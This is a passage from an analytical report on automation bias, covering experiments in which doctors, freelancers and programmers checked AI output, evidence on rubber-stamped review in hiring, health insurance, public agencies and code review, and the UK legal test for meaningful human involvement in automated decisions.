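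Asking reviewers whether they check the software's work may therefore reveal little about what they do. Their memories may also be unreliable. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots describing their decisions tended to remember confirming signs that had not been there. A reviewer who writes "payslips checked" in the file could likewise be sincere but mistaken.

Omission errors also occur in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI in diagnosis, describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers from England's National Health Service examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the fall is uncertain. But the readers were professionals doing a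 version of their own job, and the study compared the same readers' performance with and without AI.

### Wrong advice in medical experiments

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) ran an early and much-cited study of commission errors with AI, which Sánchez also reviews. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and graded each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested grade that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen the grades themselves. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

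| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The effect was smaller among more experienced radiologists but still large. These figures compare accuracy after right suggestions with accuracy after wrong ones, so part of each gap comes from the help that right suggestions gave. Inexperienced radiologists working alone might have graded fewer than 79.7% correctly, in which case the wrong suggestions did less damage than the gap implies. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of hospital software, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead even very experienced radiologists, but not how often this happens in a clinic.

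Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found that experience made a much bigger difference. Twenty radiology residents, doctors training in the specialty, read 15 written descriptions of invented breast-imaging cases. Each description came with an AI estimate of cancer risk that was either reasonable or deliberately wrong. The residents then chose what to do next, such as a biopsy or routine screening. Residents in their first three years chose correctly in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was reasonable and 45.3% when it was wrong. For residents in their fourth and fifth years, the figures were 90.7% and 89.3%.

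Wrong estimates hardly affected senior residents, although wrong suggestions misled radiologists with far more experience. One likely reason is that the errors were easier to detect in the residents' task. The descriptions already put the findings into words, so the residents didn't have to interpret an image, and the wrong estimates differed from the reasonable ones by at least 33 percentage points. The senior residents evidently noticed the errors, since their median confidence in the AI estimate was 5 out of 5 when it was reasonable and 1 when it was wrong. The junior residents' median confidence fell only from 4 to 3. Knowledge seems to protect people when it lets them see that something is wrong, but it may protect them much less when the evidence is ambiguous, as a mammogram often is. With only ten residents in each group, however, the senior residents' apparent resistance to wrong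 estimates could be partly luck.

Language models raise a further concern because they can give fluent reasons for a wrong answer. In a randomised trial described in Sánchez's review, 44 physicians worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's suggestions. One group received unmodified suggestions, and the other received suggestions with serious errors planted in three cases. The group with planted errors reasoned less accurately, even though all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Sánchez does not report how large the difference was.

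This effect may not be specific to machines. Sánchez cites another experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. Some early explanations attributed automation bias to the computer's special authority, and this result suggests they are incomplete. People may be poor at rejecting confident advice when they are unsure themselves. A benefits office faces the same practical problem whether the advice comes from software or a person, except that software can give the same wrong advice in thousands of cases.

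### Checking that fails to test the answer

Two recent studies found that people can put real work into checking a machine's recommendation and still end up confident in a wrong answer.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) hired 106 freelancers to judge an AI's answers to 48 difficult questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. The researchers told them that most of the answers were correct, but not all, and the actual share was 75%. For each question, the freelancers read the answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They became more confident in the AI's answers after this research, even when the answers were wrong. They judged 73% to 74% of the answers correctly, slightly fewer than if they had accepted every answer without research.

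Confirmation bias may explain this, since people who search for support for an answer often find some. The freelancers' lack of expertise could also explain it, because web pages about surgery or contract law can mislead a lay reader who searches with an open mind. Either way, the hours they spent did not make them a useful check. Half of them also received a list of AI-generated research questions to help them test the AI's answer, but this did not improve their accuracy. The AI models dated from 2023 and were far weaker than current ones, so the study shows how people handle plausible errors, not how often today's systems make them.

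The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues recorded checking in much more detail. Thirty-six people with at least basic knowledge of the programming language Python each wrote six short programs using a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits code directly. The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others it contained a visible failure, which caused an automatic check to fail and produced a comment explaining why. In the remaining two it contained a *silent defect*, meaning that the code broke a stated requirement but still passed the check. The researchers had warned participants that the check covered only basic functions.

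Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded result. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was almost as high when they missed a defect as when they fixed one. Time spent was a better indicator of whether they had found the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes when they had and 5.8 minutes when they had not. It is hard to say whether spending longer helped them find defects, because fixing a defect also takes time.

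In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants tried to check the work beyond running the compulsory automatic check. But in 23 tasks this was only a general precaution, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to look over its own code. One program was supposed to keep a running total of a member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the example again would not expose this defect, nor would a sensible test with a cancelled charge. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose it, because the balance should then be zero. In 35 tasks participants produced evidence that could expose the program's defect, but in five of those they looked at the evidence without realising what it meant.

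Both explanations in Skitka's report therefore seem to apply here, though failing to find the right evidence was far more common than failing to understand it. A benefits reviewer who opens every attachment but never compares the payslip dates with the date in the letter would look just as busy and miss the error in the same way.

Automation bias does not explain all of these misses. Skill mattered, since beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%. Difficulty mattered too. Participants fixed 75% of these defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest. A beginner who misses an obscure defect may lack the knowledge to find it, whether a person or an agent wrote the code. The experiment had no group that checked the same code without an agent, so it cannot show how many of the misses were due to automation bias.

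The experiment also tested whether seeing the agent fail makes people more careful. Overall, participants fixed 39% of silent defects before a visible failure and 40% after one, so there was no general improvement. The newly trained airport screeners described earlier did stay more alert, but they had seen a whole set of bags full of threats, which is a much stronger reminder than one failed check. The effect of a visible failure may also depend on what comes next. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. If the difference is real, a single success is enough to undo the warning. However, the 11 tasks came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. The paper's overall percentages also imply that participants fixed 14 silent defects after a visible failure,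 not the 13 in this breakdown, and one more fix in the smaller group would double its rate.

### Where the bias is weak or selective

Ziadeh and Knoche looked for a pattern in studies that disagreed about automation bias. They count nine that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave them decisions in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. Two more used people with relevant expertise but gave them tasks unlike their own work. Three had experts doing their own kind of task and found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that found no bias also had experts doing their own kind of task.

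The survey's explanation is that people with no reason to care about a decision do the minimum. This is plausible and fits the earlier evidence on effort and reward, but the numbers are small, and the breakdown adds up to ten studies with bias instead of nine. Many of the studies that found bias also asked people to predict the future, which is harder than judging what is already in a file, so the type of participant may not be the whole explanation. The two mammography studies also weaken any claim that experts are safe from automation bias in their own field, since both tested professionals on the kind of image they read at work. But the tests had no consequences for patients, so motivation could still account for some of the effect.

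A benefits reviewer has more expertise and more at stake than an online participant, so the most dramatic laboratory figures may not apply to an office. But the reviewer also makes hundreds of decisions a day and seldom hears what happened to the claimant, and so may lack the motivation that the survey's explanation requires.

Researchers can also reach different conclusions because they define automation bias differently. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) report three experiments in the Netherlands that compared advice from an algorithm with the same advice from a human expert. People did not follow the algorithm more readily, so the researchers concluded that they had found no automation bias. That conclusion is reasonable if automation bias means trusting machines more than people. This report defines it as giving a machine's output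 more weight than the evidence justifies. Someone who gives too much weight to both kinds of advice is biased under this definition, but would produce the same result in these experiments.

The Dutch researchers also tested for *selective adherence*, the tendency to follow advice when it matches a stereotype about the person concerned and to question it when it does not. They found it in one experiment with members of the public, for both human and algorithmic advice. They did not find it when they repeated the design with civil servants, which is the one direct test among officials. That experiment took place soon after a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits, which may have made officials more alert to the risk. The evidence that officials follow algorithms selectively is therefore weaker than the idea's popularity suggests.

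Selective adherence would still be worth looking for in an office, because the usual rates can hide it. Suppose the day's 8 errors are all wrong refusals, 4 affecting claimants from one ethnic group and 4 from another. A reviewer who catches 3 errors in the first group and 1 in the second has a catch rate of 50%, the same as one who catches 2 in each. The software wrongly refused the same number of claimants in each group, but the first reviewer's selective doubt made the outcomes unequal. Eight errors are far too few to establish such a pattern, so an office would need to collect errors over many days.

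### When it makes sense to defer

One objection to much of this research is that deferring to a system more accurate than oneself is rational. If the software is right 98% of the time and the reviewer alone would be right 90% of the time, a reviewer who always accepts its recommendations will make fewer mistakes than one who always relies on their own judgement. On this view, researchers who count only the wrong recommendations that reviewers follow are faulting a sensible policy, because the same policy leads reviewers to follow many more right ones.

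Another experiment by Recchia and colleagues supports the objection. In it, 192 people each answered four difficult questions, then questioned an AI model about them and gave a final answer. The model's own answer was right on three of the four. Participants were right 55% of the time before consulting it and 71% afterwards, but would have scored 75% by copying its answers. They gave the right final answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model was wrong, a respectable catch rate of 38%. But they gave the wrong one in roughly 100 of the 576 cases where it was right, which outweighed the errors they caught.

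People can rely on a machine too much in some cases and too little in others. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians scored a median of 76% on diagnostic reasoning with access to the language model GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. If the mammography experiment's percentages are applied to its last 40 images, inexperienced radiologists graded about 62% correctly, while copying every suggestion would have given them 70%. They followed most of the wrong suggestions and also rejected too many right ones.

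Still, the objection is a reason to accept the machine's answer often, not to stop examining the evidence. Suppose the reviewer in the invented office judged each case before seeing the recommendation and was right 90% of the time, and that the reviewer's mistakes were independent of the software's. The day's 400 cases would then divide as follows.

| The reviewer's own view | Cases | Wrong recommendations | Share wrong |
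|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the software | 354 | 0.8 | 0.2% |
| Disagrees with the software | 46 | 7.2 | 15.5% |

Even when the reviewer and the software disagree, the software is right about 85% of the time. A reviewer who overrode all 46 of those recommendations would catch 7.2 errors and make 39 false overrides. But a disagreement raises the chance that the software is wrong from 2% to 15.5%, which makes a closer look easier to justify. In the earlier example, a three-minute check made sense for the reviewer only if a missed error would lose them more than 188 minutes. When there is a disagreement, that threshold falls to about 24 minutes. It is therefore rational for the reviewer to investigate disagreements, and to override only if the investigation supports it.

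Automation bias is harmful because it hides these disagreements. If seeing the recommendation first persuades the reviewer in half the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed, 3.6 of the 7.2 errors move into the group that appears to need no further attention. The reviewer does not feel that they are deferring, because by then they agree with the recommendation. The real numbers would be worse than those in the table, because a smudged payslip may lead the reviewer and the software to the same error, and shared errors never appear as disagreements.

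Always deferring may be rational for a reviewer with limited knowledge, but it leaves the organisation paying for a check that cannot catch errors. If nobody in the office can tell a wrong recommendation from a right one with the information available, the sensible response is to provide better information or stop calling the step a check.

### Telling sound reliance from bias

To separate the two, researchers have to measure both how often people follow wrong advice and how well they do on the same cases without advice. Suppose that two reviewers each approve 55% of the wrong recommendations they see, so both get 45% of those cases right. Working alone, one would have got 50% right and the other 85%. The recommendations lowered the weaker reviewer's accuracy on these cases by 5 percentage points and the stronger one's by 40, yet counting only their approvals of wrong recommendations would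 make them look equally biased. The residents' experiment has this problem, because it classed a decision as automation bias when it matched the AI's wrong suggestion, and some junior residents would probably have made the same mistake unprompted.

Researchers also need to measure the effects of right and wrong advice separately, comparing each with how people perform without advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, and wrong advice made them less accurate than they had been without any. Whether such an aid does more good than harm therefore depends on how often it is wrong, so an experiment in which 30% of the advice is wrong can't show whether the aid would help an office where 2% is wrong. Reweighting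 the results to match the office's error rate would not be reliable either, because people may behave differently when errors are rare, as the prevalence effect suggests.

The hardest part is deciding how much weight the advice deserved, which depends on what participants knew about the machine's record and what other evidence they had. The answer is unusually clear in the 1999 flight experiment. Students knew that the gauges were always right and that the monitor was not, so they had no good reason to believe the monitor when the two conflicted. Obeying it might have saved them some effort, but they could not have expected it to make them more accurate. In the mammography experiment, radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row and were looking at images that skilled people can read differently, so some deference was reasonable. The published percentages are not enough to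 determine how much.

A study of benefit reviewers could help distinguish automation bias from other missed errors by recording what each file contained and which documents the reviewer opened. If a letter in the file plainly contradicts a wrong refusal, and the reviewer either leaves it unopened or reads it and upholds the refusal anyway, a careful person with the same file would have done better. If nothing in the file contradicts the refusal, a careful person would have upheld it too, so the missed error lowers the catch rate but is not evidence of automation bias.

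## What happens to review in working organisations

Employers, insurers and public agencies usually don't know which recommendations are wrong, whereas experimenters do because they planted the errors. The evidence from working organisations therefore comes from inspections, leaked documents, court filings and activity logs. These can show how quickly people approved recommendations or how often they changed them, but hardly ever what share of errors they caught. They suggest that review becomes less thorough in practice, much as the experiments would suggest, although the best-known cases rest partly on allegations that no court has yet decided.

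### Hiring

Recruitment software often gives each applicant a score for "fit", based on a written application or a skills test. A hiring manager sees the scores on a dashboard and picks people for the next stage. The UK regulator, the ICO, examined employers' practices and found that most regarded this as decision support because a manager made the selection. But it concluded in *Meaningful human involvement*, part of its 2026 findings on recruitment, that employers were in practice using the tools to make decisions with no meaningful human involvement.

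In one case study, software marked each job candidate red, amber or green, and a manager could also open the candidate's answers. The manager had been trained to review all the scores, but concentrated on the green candidates, looked at some of the amber ones, and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treated the red candidates' rejections as rubber-stamped and therefore as solely automated. Two applicants for the same job could therefore get different kinds of decision, one made by a manager who weighed up their answers and the other based only on a score.

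One would expect a manager with a few places to fill and a long list of applicants to take this shortcut, but it leaves one kind of error almost entirely unchecked. The manager may notice a weak candidate wrongly marked green when reading the answers or at the interview, but nobody reads the answers of a strong candidate wrongly marked red, and the employer never learns how that person would have done. A manager who judges the software by the candidates they meet may therefore think it more accurate than it is.

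An average time per case can hide the same pattern. Suppose a manager, like the reviewer in the invented office, has seven hours to review 400 applications. Spending four minutes on each of 80 green candidates leaves 100 minutes for the other 320, or about 19 seconds each, but the average across all 400 is 63 seconds.

The ICO's evidence is good on what employers told the regulator and could demonstrate, but it is not quantitative. The ICO refers to a "high volume of applications" and to patterns it "frequently" saw, but gives no volumes, review times or share of scores that managers departed from. It also worded its main observation cautiously, saying the evidence suggested that managers were unlikely to look at lower-scoring candidates. The findings do not show how many rejected candidates deserved to go further.

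Survey results are more reassuring. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the likely effects of its new guidance, cites government research in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs. Some 67% reported significant checking and only 2% reported no oversight. These figures cover all uses of AI, most of which have nothing to do with hiring, so they don't directly contradict the recruitment findings. But the employers in the ICO's inquiry would probably also have said, in good faith, that they check AI outputs, because their managers did look at the dashboard. People may describe the check they believe in rather than the one they carry out, like the pilots who said a fire message alone was not enough and then acted on one.

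The same problem affects estimates of how common automated decisions are. According to the assessment, 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data said they used automated decision-making in 2024, as did 10% of large ones. It suggests the true figure is low because many systems retain some human involvement. The recruitment findings weaken that inference, since most of the employers there also believed they had human involvement. In a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, 37% of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel professionals said they automated rejections entirely, which is higher than the official figures. But the two surveys asked different people about different things, and neither involved observing anyone review an application.

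### Health insurance

American health insurers can refuse to pay for care they consider medically unnecessary, and their policies commonly promise that a doctor or other clinician will make that judgement. Patients have sued two of the largest insurers, Cigna and UnitedHealth, alleging that software made it instead. Cigna's doctors allegedly approved denials too fast to have read anything, while UnitedHealth's staff allegedly came under pressure to follow the software's prediction.

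Cigna's software, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), checks whether the company accepts the test or treatment on a claim for the diagnosis given. In March 2023 ProPublica reported, from internal documents, that Cigna's doctors had used the system to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. At that speed, 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. *Cigna sued over new AI-powered claims system* (Becker's ASC) dates the two months to 2022. According to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023), ProPublica and the law firm that later sued Cigna both concluded that doctors must have been confirming the software's decisions in bulk.

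The lawsuit also alleges that one medical director rejected 60,000 claims in a month. This allegation is useful because it doesn't depend on how anyone timed the work. A doctor who worked 20 eight-hour days and did nothing else would have had 9.6 seconds per claim. One of the original plaintiffs had been referred for an ultrasound because of a suspected risk of ovarian cancer. A doctor would need more than 9.6 seconds to look for a reason like that in the medical records.

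Cigna rejects this account. In its motion to dismiss the California lawsuit, it called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory" and argued that the lawsuits are based on a misunderstanding of how PxDx works and when the company uses it, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. It made much the same argument in a parallel case in Connecticut, according to Law360's *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (2023). Cigna has also said publicly that it uses the system for common, low-cost tests and procedures, and only after patients have received them. If so, patients risked a bill rather than a refusal of treatment, and a doctor may have had little to decide once the codes failed to match. That would explain why the reviews were short, but it would not show that a doctor examined each claim.

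The courts have not settled who is right. Bloomberg Law's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that in March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd let part of the California case continue. He dismissed the claims for denial of benefits because the plaintiffs had not alleged enough facts, but he allowed the plaintiffs to try again. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the two sides were still questioning witnesses. Their *Joint Stipulation* (2026) proposes that the plaintiffs file their request to represent a wider class of customers on 29 October 2026. The schedule then in force set the trial for November 2027.

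UnitedHealth's case concerns older patients who need nursing or rehabilitation after leaving hospital. They belong to Medicare Advantage plans, in which a private insurer provides the benefits of Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. Software called nH Predict projects how long each patient will need care. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29*, the health news site STAT reported that managers had set clinical staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days projected. For a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours, so a goal that applied to each patient would have left almost no room for judgement. If the goal applied to the average across patients, staff could have extended some stays only by shortening others.

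The company says that nH Predict is only "a guide", and UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) describes how staff make coverage decisions. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve coverage but may not deny it. When they can't establish that care is necessary, they refer the case to one of about 122 physicians, who reviews the patient's clinical information individually. These physicians have eight to twelve weeks of training. The description comes from sworn statements by company staff, and the plaintiffs dispute that the process works this way. It also omits how many cases each physician handles and how often they depart from the projection, which matters because requiring a physician to make denials protects patients only if the physician has the time and freedom to disagree.

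In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims, including bad faith and unjust enrichment, as Bloomberg Government's *UnitedHealthcare AI Lawsuit Can Proceed, Federal Judge Rules* (2025) reports. He let the contract claims proceed, which depend on whether the company honoured its statement that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. At this stage a court decides only whether the allegations would support a claim if true.

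The most informative later ruling is the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026). It requires the company to produce documents on how nH Predict works and on how care coordinators and medical directors are evaluated, paid and disciplined. Those documents could show whether the 1% goal existed and whether anyone was penalised for missing it. The order expressly leaves for later whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

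The order also cites a 2024 report by Senate investigators, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and the tool it runs, nH Predict. This is the firmest number in the case, but naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures when it took over managing this care in July 2019, so the rise could have come from the software, the staff or the procedures. A higher denial rate also doesn't show by itself that the extra denials were wrong.

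In September 2026 the court allowed UnitedHealth Group to amend its formal reply to the lawsuit and, in a *Scheduling Order* (2026), moved the plaintiffs' deadline for naming experts to 14 October. The company's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies the central allegations and points out that the court has not certified a class. As with Cigna, no court has found that software replaced a doctor.

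### Public administration

Public agencies have published figures for how often staff change the software's recommendations, which the insurance cases lack, and the rates are low. From 2014, job centres in Poland used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could receive. A clerk interviewed each person, saw the resulting profile and could change it. Clerks did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, according to official statistics that Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights organisation, reported in 2015. Critics attributed this to lack of time, fear of supervisors' reactions and a belief that the computer was objective. The government abolished the system after Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against its legal basis.

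In Catalonia, prison staff use a tool called RisCanvi to assess the risk that a prisoner will reoffend or become violent. Press reports in 2021 said that staff changed about 3% of its ratings. Spanish police use another tool, VioGén, to estimate the danger to women who have reported violence by a partner. An external audit by the Eticas Foundation in 2022 reported that officers kept its rating in about 95% of cases. The rules let officers raise a rating but not lower it, so the 95% may include ratings that officers thought were too high but could not change.

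The Polish figure could also understate how often clerks influenced the result. Clerks entered the answers from which the software calculated the profile, so a clerk who wanted a different result could have recorded an ambiguous answer differently. This would not have counted as an override.

None of these percentages measures how long staff spent on a case or how many ratings were wrong. In a rare case, researchers could identify some wrong scores at a child-welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline workers there use software that calculates a risk score from 1 to 20 from administrative records to help them decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault miscalculated some of the inputs, so workers saw scores that differed from those the tool should have produced. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for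 Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores afterwards and compared them with what the workers had done.

Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even for high scores, where deciding not to investigate required a supervisor's approval. They had not been told about the fault. They probably doubted the wrong scores because they had heard the caller's account and could look at the family's records themselves, so they could judge the risk without relying on the score.

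This is good evidence that experienced staff do not always defer to the tool, because the errors arose in ordinary work with real families. However, the study's standard was the score the tool would have given if it had worked properly, which may itself be a poor guide to whether a child is in danger. The study therefore shows that staff partly compensated for a malfunction, but not that they would notice when a tool works as designed and is still wrong.

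### Software

Programmers usually submit changes to a shared program as a *pull request*, a set of edits that a colleague can read and comment on before anyone merges it into the main code. Each step leaves a record, so software companies can follow review in far more detail than a benefits office can. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer with the help of AI.

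By April 2026 the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, with only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that human reviewers approved without comment stayed at about 50%.

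The amount of human review increased, but the percentages don't show this because the volume tripled. For every 100 pull requests at the start, the figures imply roughly the following.

| | At the start | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| With a human review | 89 | 211 |
| With a written human comment | 39 | 65 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |

People were reviewing more than twice as many changes as before, and about nine times as many changes went through without any human review. The changes without human review were partly the result of policy, because late in the period the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. A manager can decide that this is acceptable for low-risk changes. The growth in silent approvals, where a reviewer approves a change without commenting, looks more like the result of reviewers having too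 much to review. The median reviewer continued to comment on about three pull requests a month while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Some of these approvals may still have followed a careful reading of a change that needed no comment, but the logs don't show which ones.

The study does not find that reviewers became careless specifically about code written by AI. With the author, the month and the size of the change held constant, AI-written pull requests were as likely as others to receive a human review. They received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merging. That time includes waiting, so it does not show how long anyone spent reading.

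Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed projects used for AI research and found that people reviewed AI-written pull requests less often, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that it came from a few prolific contributors. Comments per line of code declined for both AI-written and other changes.

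*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had submitted to popular projects. About 61% had no recorded review of any kind, and a person took part in reviewing 5,350 (16%). According to the paper, maintainers may inspect code without leaving a comment, so 16% is a minimum for human attention.

Less human review would matter little if code quality held up, and He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that were *reverts*, which undo an earlier change, declined slightly. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were also no more likely to submit a fix than a new feature. The paper describes the share of pull requests merged as essentially flat, although a footnote gives a drop from 91% to 85%. The merge rate is a poor measure of quality because lenient reviewers would raise it.

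Reverts are better evidence, since a large increase in broken code would probably have led to more of them. But a revert happens only if somebody notices the defect and chooses to undo the change instead of patching it. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 changes contain a defect and that one in ten of the defects that get through leads to a revert. If reviewers catch 40% of the defects, 30 get through and cause 3 reverts. If they catch only 20%, 40 get through and cause 4. Halving the catch rate therefore raises the revert rate only from 0.3% to 0.4% of changes, and a shift in the mix of work could easily hide that increase.

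Flat reverts therefore have several possible explanations. The human reviews that disappeared may have caught few defects, or the AI reviewers may have caught them instead. The code may also contain more undiscovered defects, or may have become harder to maintain, which would take longer than the study period to show. He and colleagues conclude that the evidence counts against a sudden drop in quality but can't rule out problems that develop more slowly. The company was also unusually favourable to AI and set no limits on spending for the tools, so its experience may not be typical.

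### What speed and override figures can prove

Time per case limits how much a reviewer can have examined. At 240 words a minute, a person reads about five words in 1.2 seconds and about 250 in the invented office's 63 seconds. If a reviewer spent only a few seconds on a case, a claim that they read and considered the file in that time is false. The decision may still have been correct, because the software may have been right or the case may have depended on a single code that a doctor could recognise at once.

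But the figure has to cover all of the reviewer's work. If a doctor reads 50 files in one program and then approves them together in another, the second program's log will show a second spent on each. Dividing a person's working hours by the number of cases avoids this problem, so the 60,000 claims alleged against one Cigna doctor would be harder to explain than the 1.2-second average. The only innocent explanation would be that other people had read the files. A long review time is much weaker evidence than a short one, since a file can stay open while the reviewer answers the telephone.

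An override rate is harder to interpret, but it can set a limit too. Let *r* be the override rate, *p* the share of recommendations that are wrong, *C* the catch rate, and *F* the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer wrongly changes. If the reviewer changes every error they detect, then

*r* = *p* × *C* + (1 − *p*) × *F*

Since *F* can't be negative, *C* can't be more than *r*/*p*. The table shows the highest possible catch rate for override rates like those reported in Poland and Spain.

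| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Override rate 1% | Override rate 3% | Override rate 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| 20% | 5% | 15% | 25% |

The published figure, that clerks changed fewer than 1% of the Polish profiles, doesn't show what share of the errors they caught, because that depends on how many profiles were wrong. If one in ten was wrong, the clerks caught fewer than a tenth of the errors, but if only one in 200 was wrong, they could have caught them all. With risk ratings, it is also hard to define an error, since a prisoner rated low risk who later reoffends may still have been low risk.

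Under the formula, the catch rate could be zero, since all the changes could be false overrides. A manager who sets a minimum override rate to prove that reviewers are thinking may just get more false overrides.

Review times and override rates are more informative together. If reviewers spend ten minutes on each file and change 1% of recommendations, the software may be very good or the reviewers may be deferring to it. If they spend one second on each file and change 1%, they cannot be reading the files before agreeing, even if every decision is correct.

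## What the law counts as real human review

In the UK and the European Union, special rules apply to important decisions that software takes alone, and an organisation cannot avoid them just by having a person click "approve". If the reviewer adds nothing, the decision may count as automated, even if it is correct. The organisation then has more duties to the person affected than it would for a human decision, and in some cases it is not allowed to decide that way at all.

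*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by LOTI, a London local-government technology body, and the law firm Shoosmiths, describes two legal roles for human review. Review helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and data protection law can also require it in its own right. Even when a decision is not solely automated, other laws often impose duties of review and transparency, particularly in the public sector.

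### The UK test

The current UK test has applied in full since 5 February 2026. It is in article 22A of the UK GDPR, the country's general data protection law, as amended by the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The extra duties apply only if the decision is also significant, meaning it has a legal or similarly serious effect on the person. The ICO's draft guidance of 31 March 2026 gives access to housing support as an example of a legal effect, so the invented office's decisions would count as significant.

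Under the ICO's draft, an automated output must also involve some evaluation of personal information to count as a decision. A shop's payment system that rejects certain types of card doesn't meet this test, because it only applies a rule that a person set. A benefits program that refuses every claim above a fixed income limit looks more like the payment system, while one that estimates whether a claimant's stated income is plausible is evaluating the claimant.

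When a significant decision is solely automated, the organisation must tell the person about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. For most decisions, these safeguards are now the main legal consequence of being solely automated. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the reform as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. The new provisions do not apply to decisions taken before they came into force.

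A stricter rule remains for "special category" data, such as information about health, ethnicity or religion. An organisation may base a significant, solely automated decision on such data only if the person has given explicit consent, or if there is a substantial public interest in using the data and the decision is either necessary for a contract or has a basis in law.

Suppose the invented office pays a supplement to disabled claimants, and its software uses their medical evidence. As long as a reviewer properly considers each file, this restriction does not apply. If the reviewer starts approving everything without properly considering it, the office needs one of the permitted grounds, even if the software and written procedure have not changed. Without one, its decisions are unlawful.

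Parliament set a much weaker test for the intelligence services. The corresponding rules cover their decisions only if no person has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the outcome. Someone who approves 400 cases without reading them had that opportunity in every case, so the rules would not cover those decisions. An ordinary employer or council can't rely on the same argument, because article 22A counts only "meaningful" human involvement.

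The Act also requires anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision depends on *profiling*, the automated use of personal data to assess or predict things about someone. According to the ICO, this matters because reviewers often find profiling too complex to explain or challenge. A benefits reviewer can recalculate an income from four payslips, but may have no way to check a fraud score that combines dozens of facts about the claimant. Even after looking at everything on the screen, the reviewer may have little basis for disagreeing with the score.

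With Parliament's approval, the Secretary of State may make regulations setting out which arrangements do or do not count as meaningful human involvement.

### What the ICO expects of a reviewer

The Act does not define "meaningful", so the ICO's draft is the most detailed official account of what a reviewer has to do. It lists five criteria and makes clear that there may be others. The reviewer should:

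- review the decision at a point where doing so can affect the outcome;
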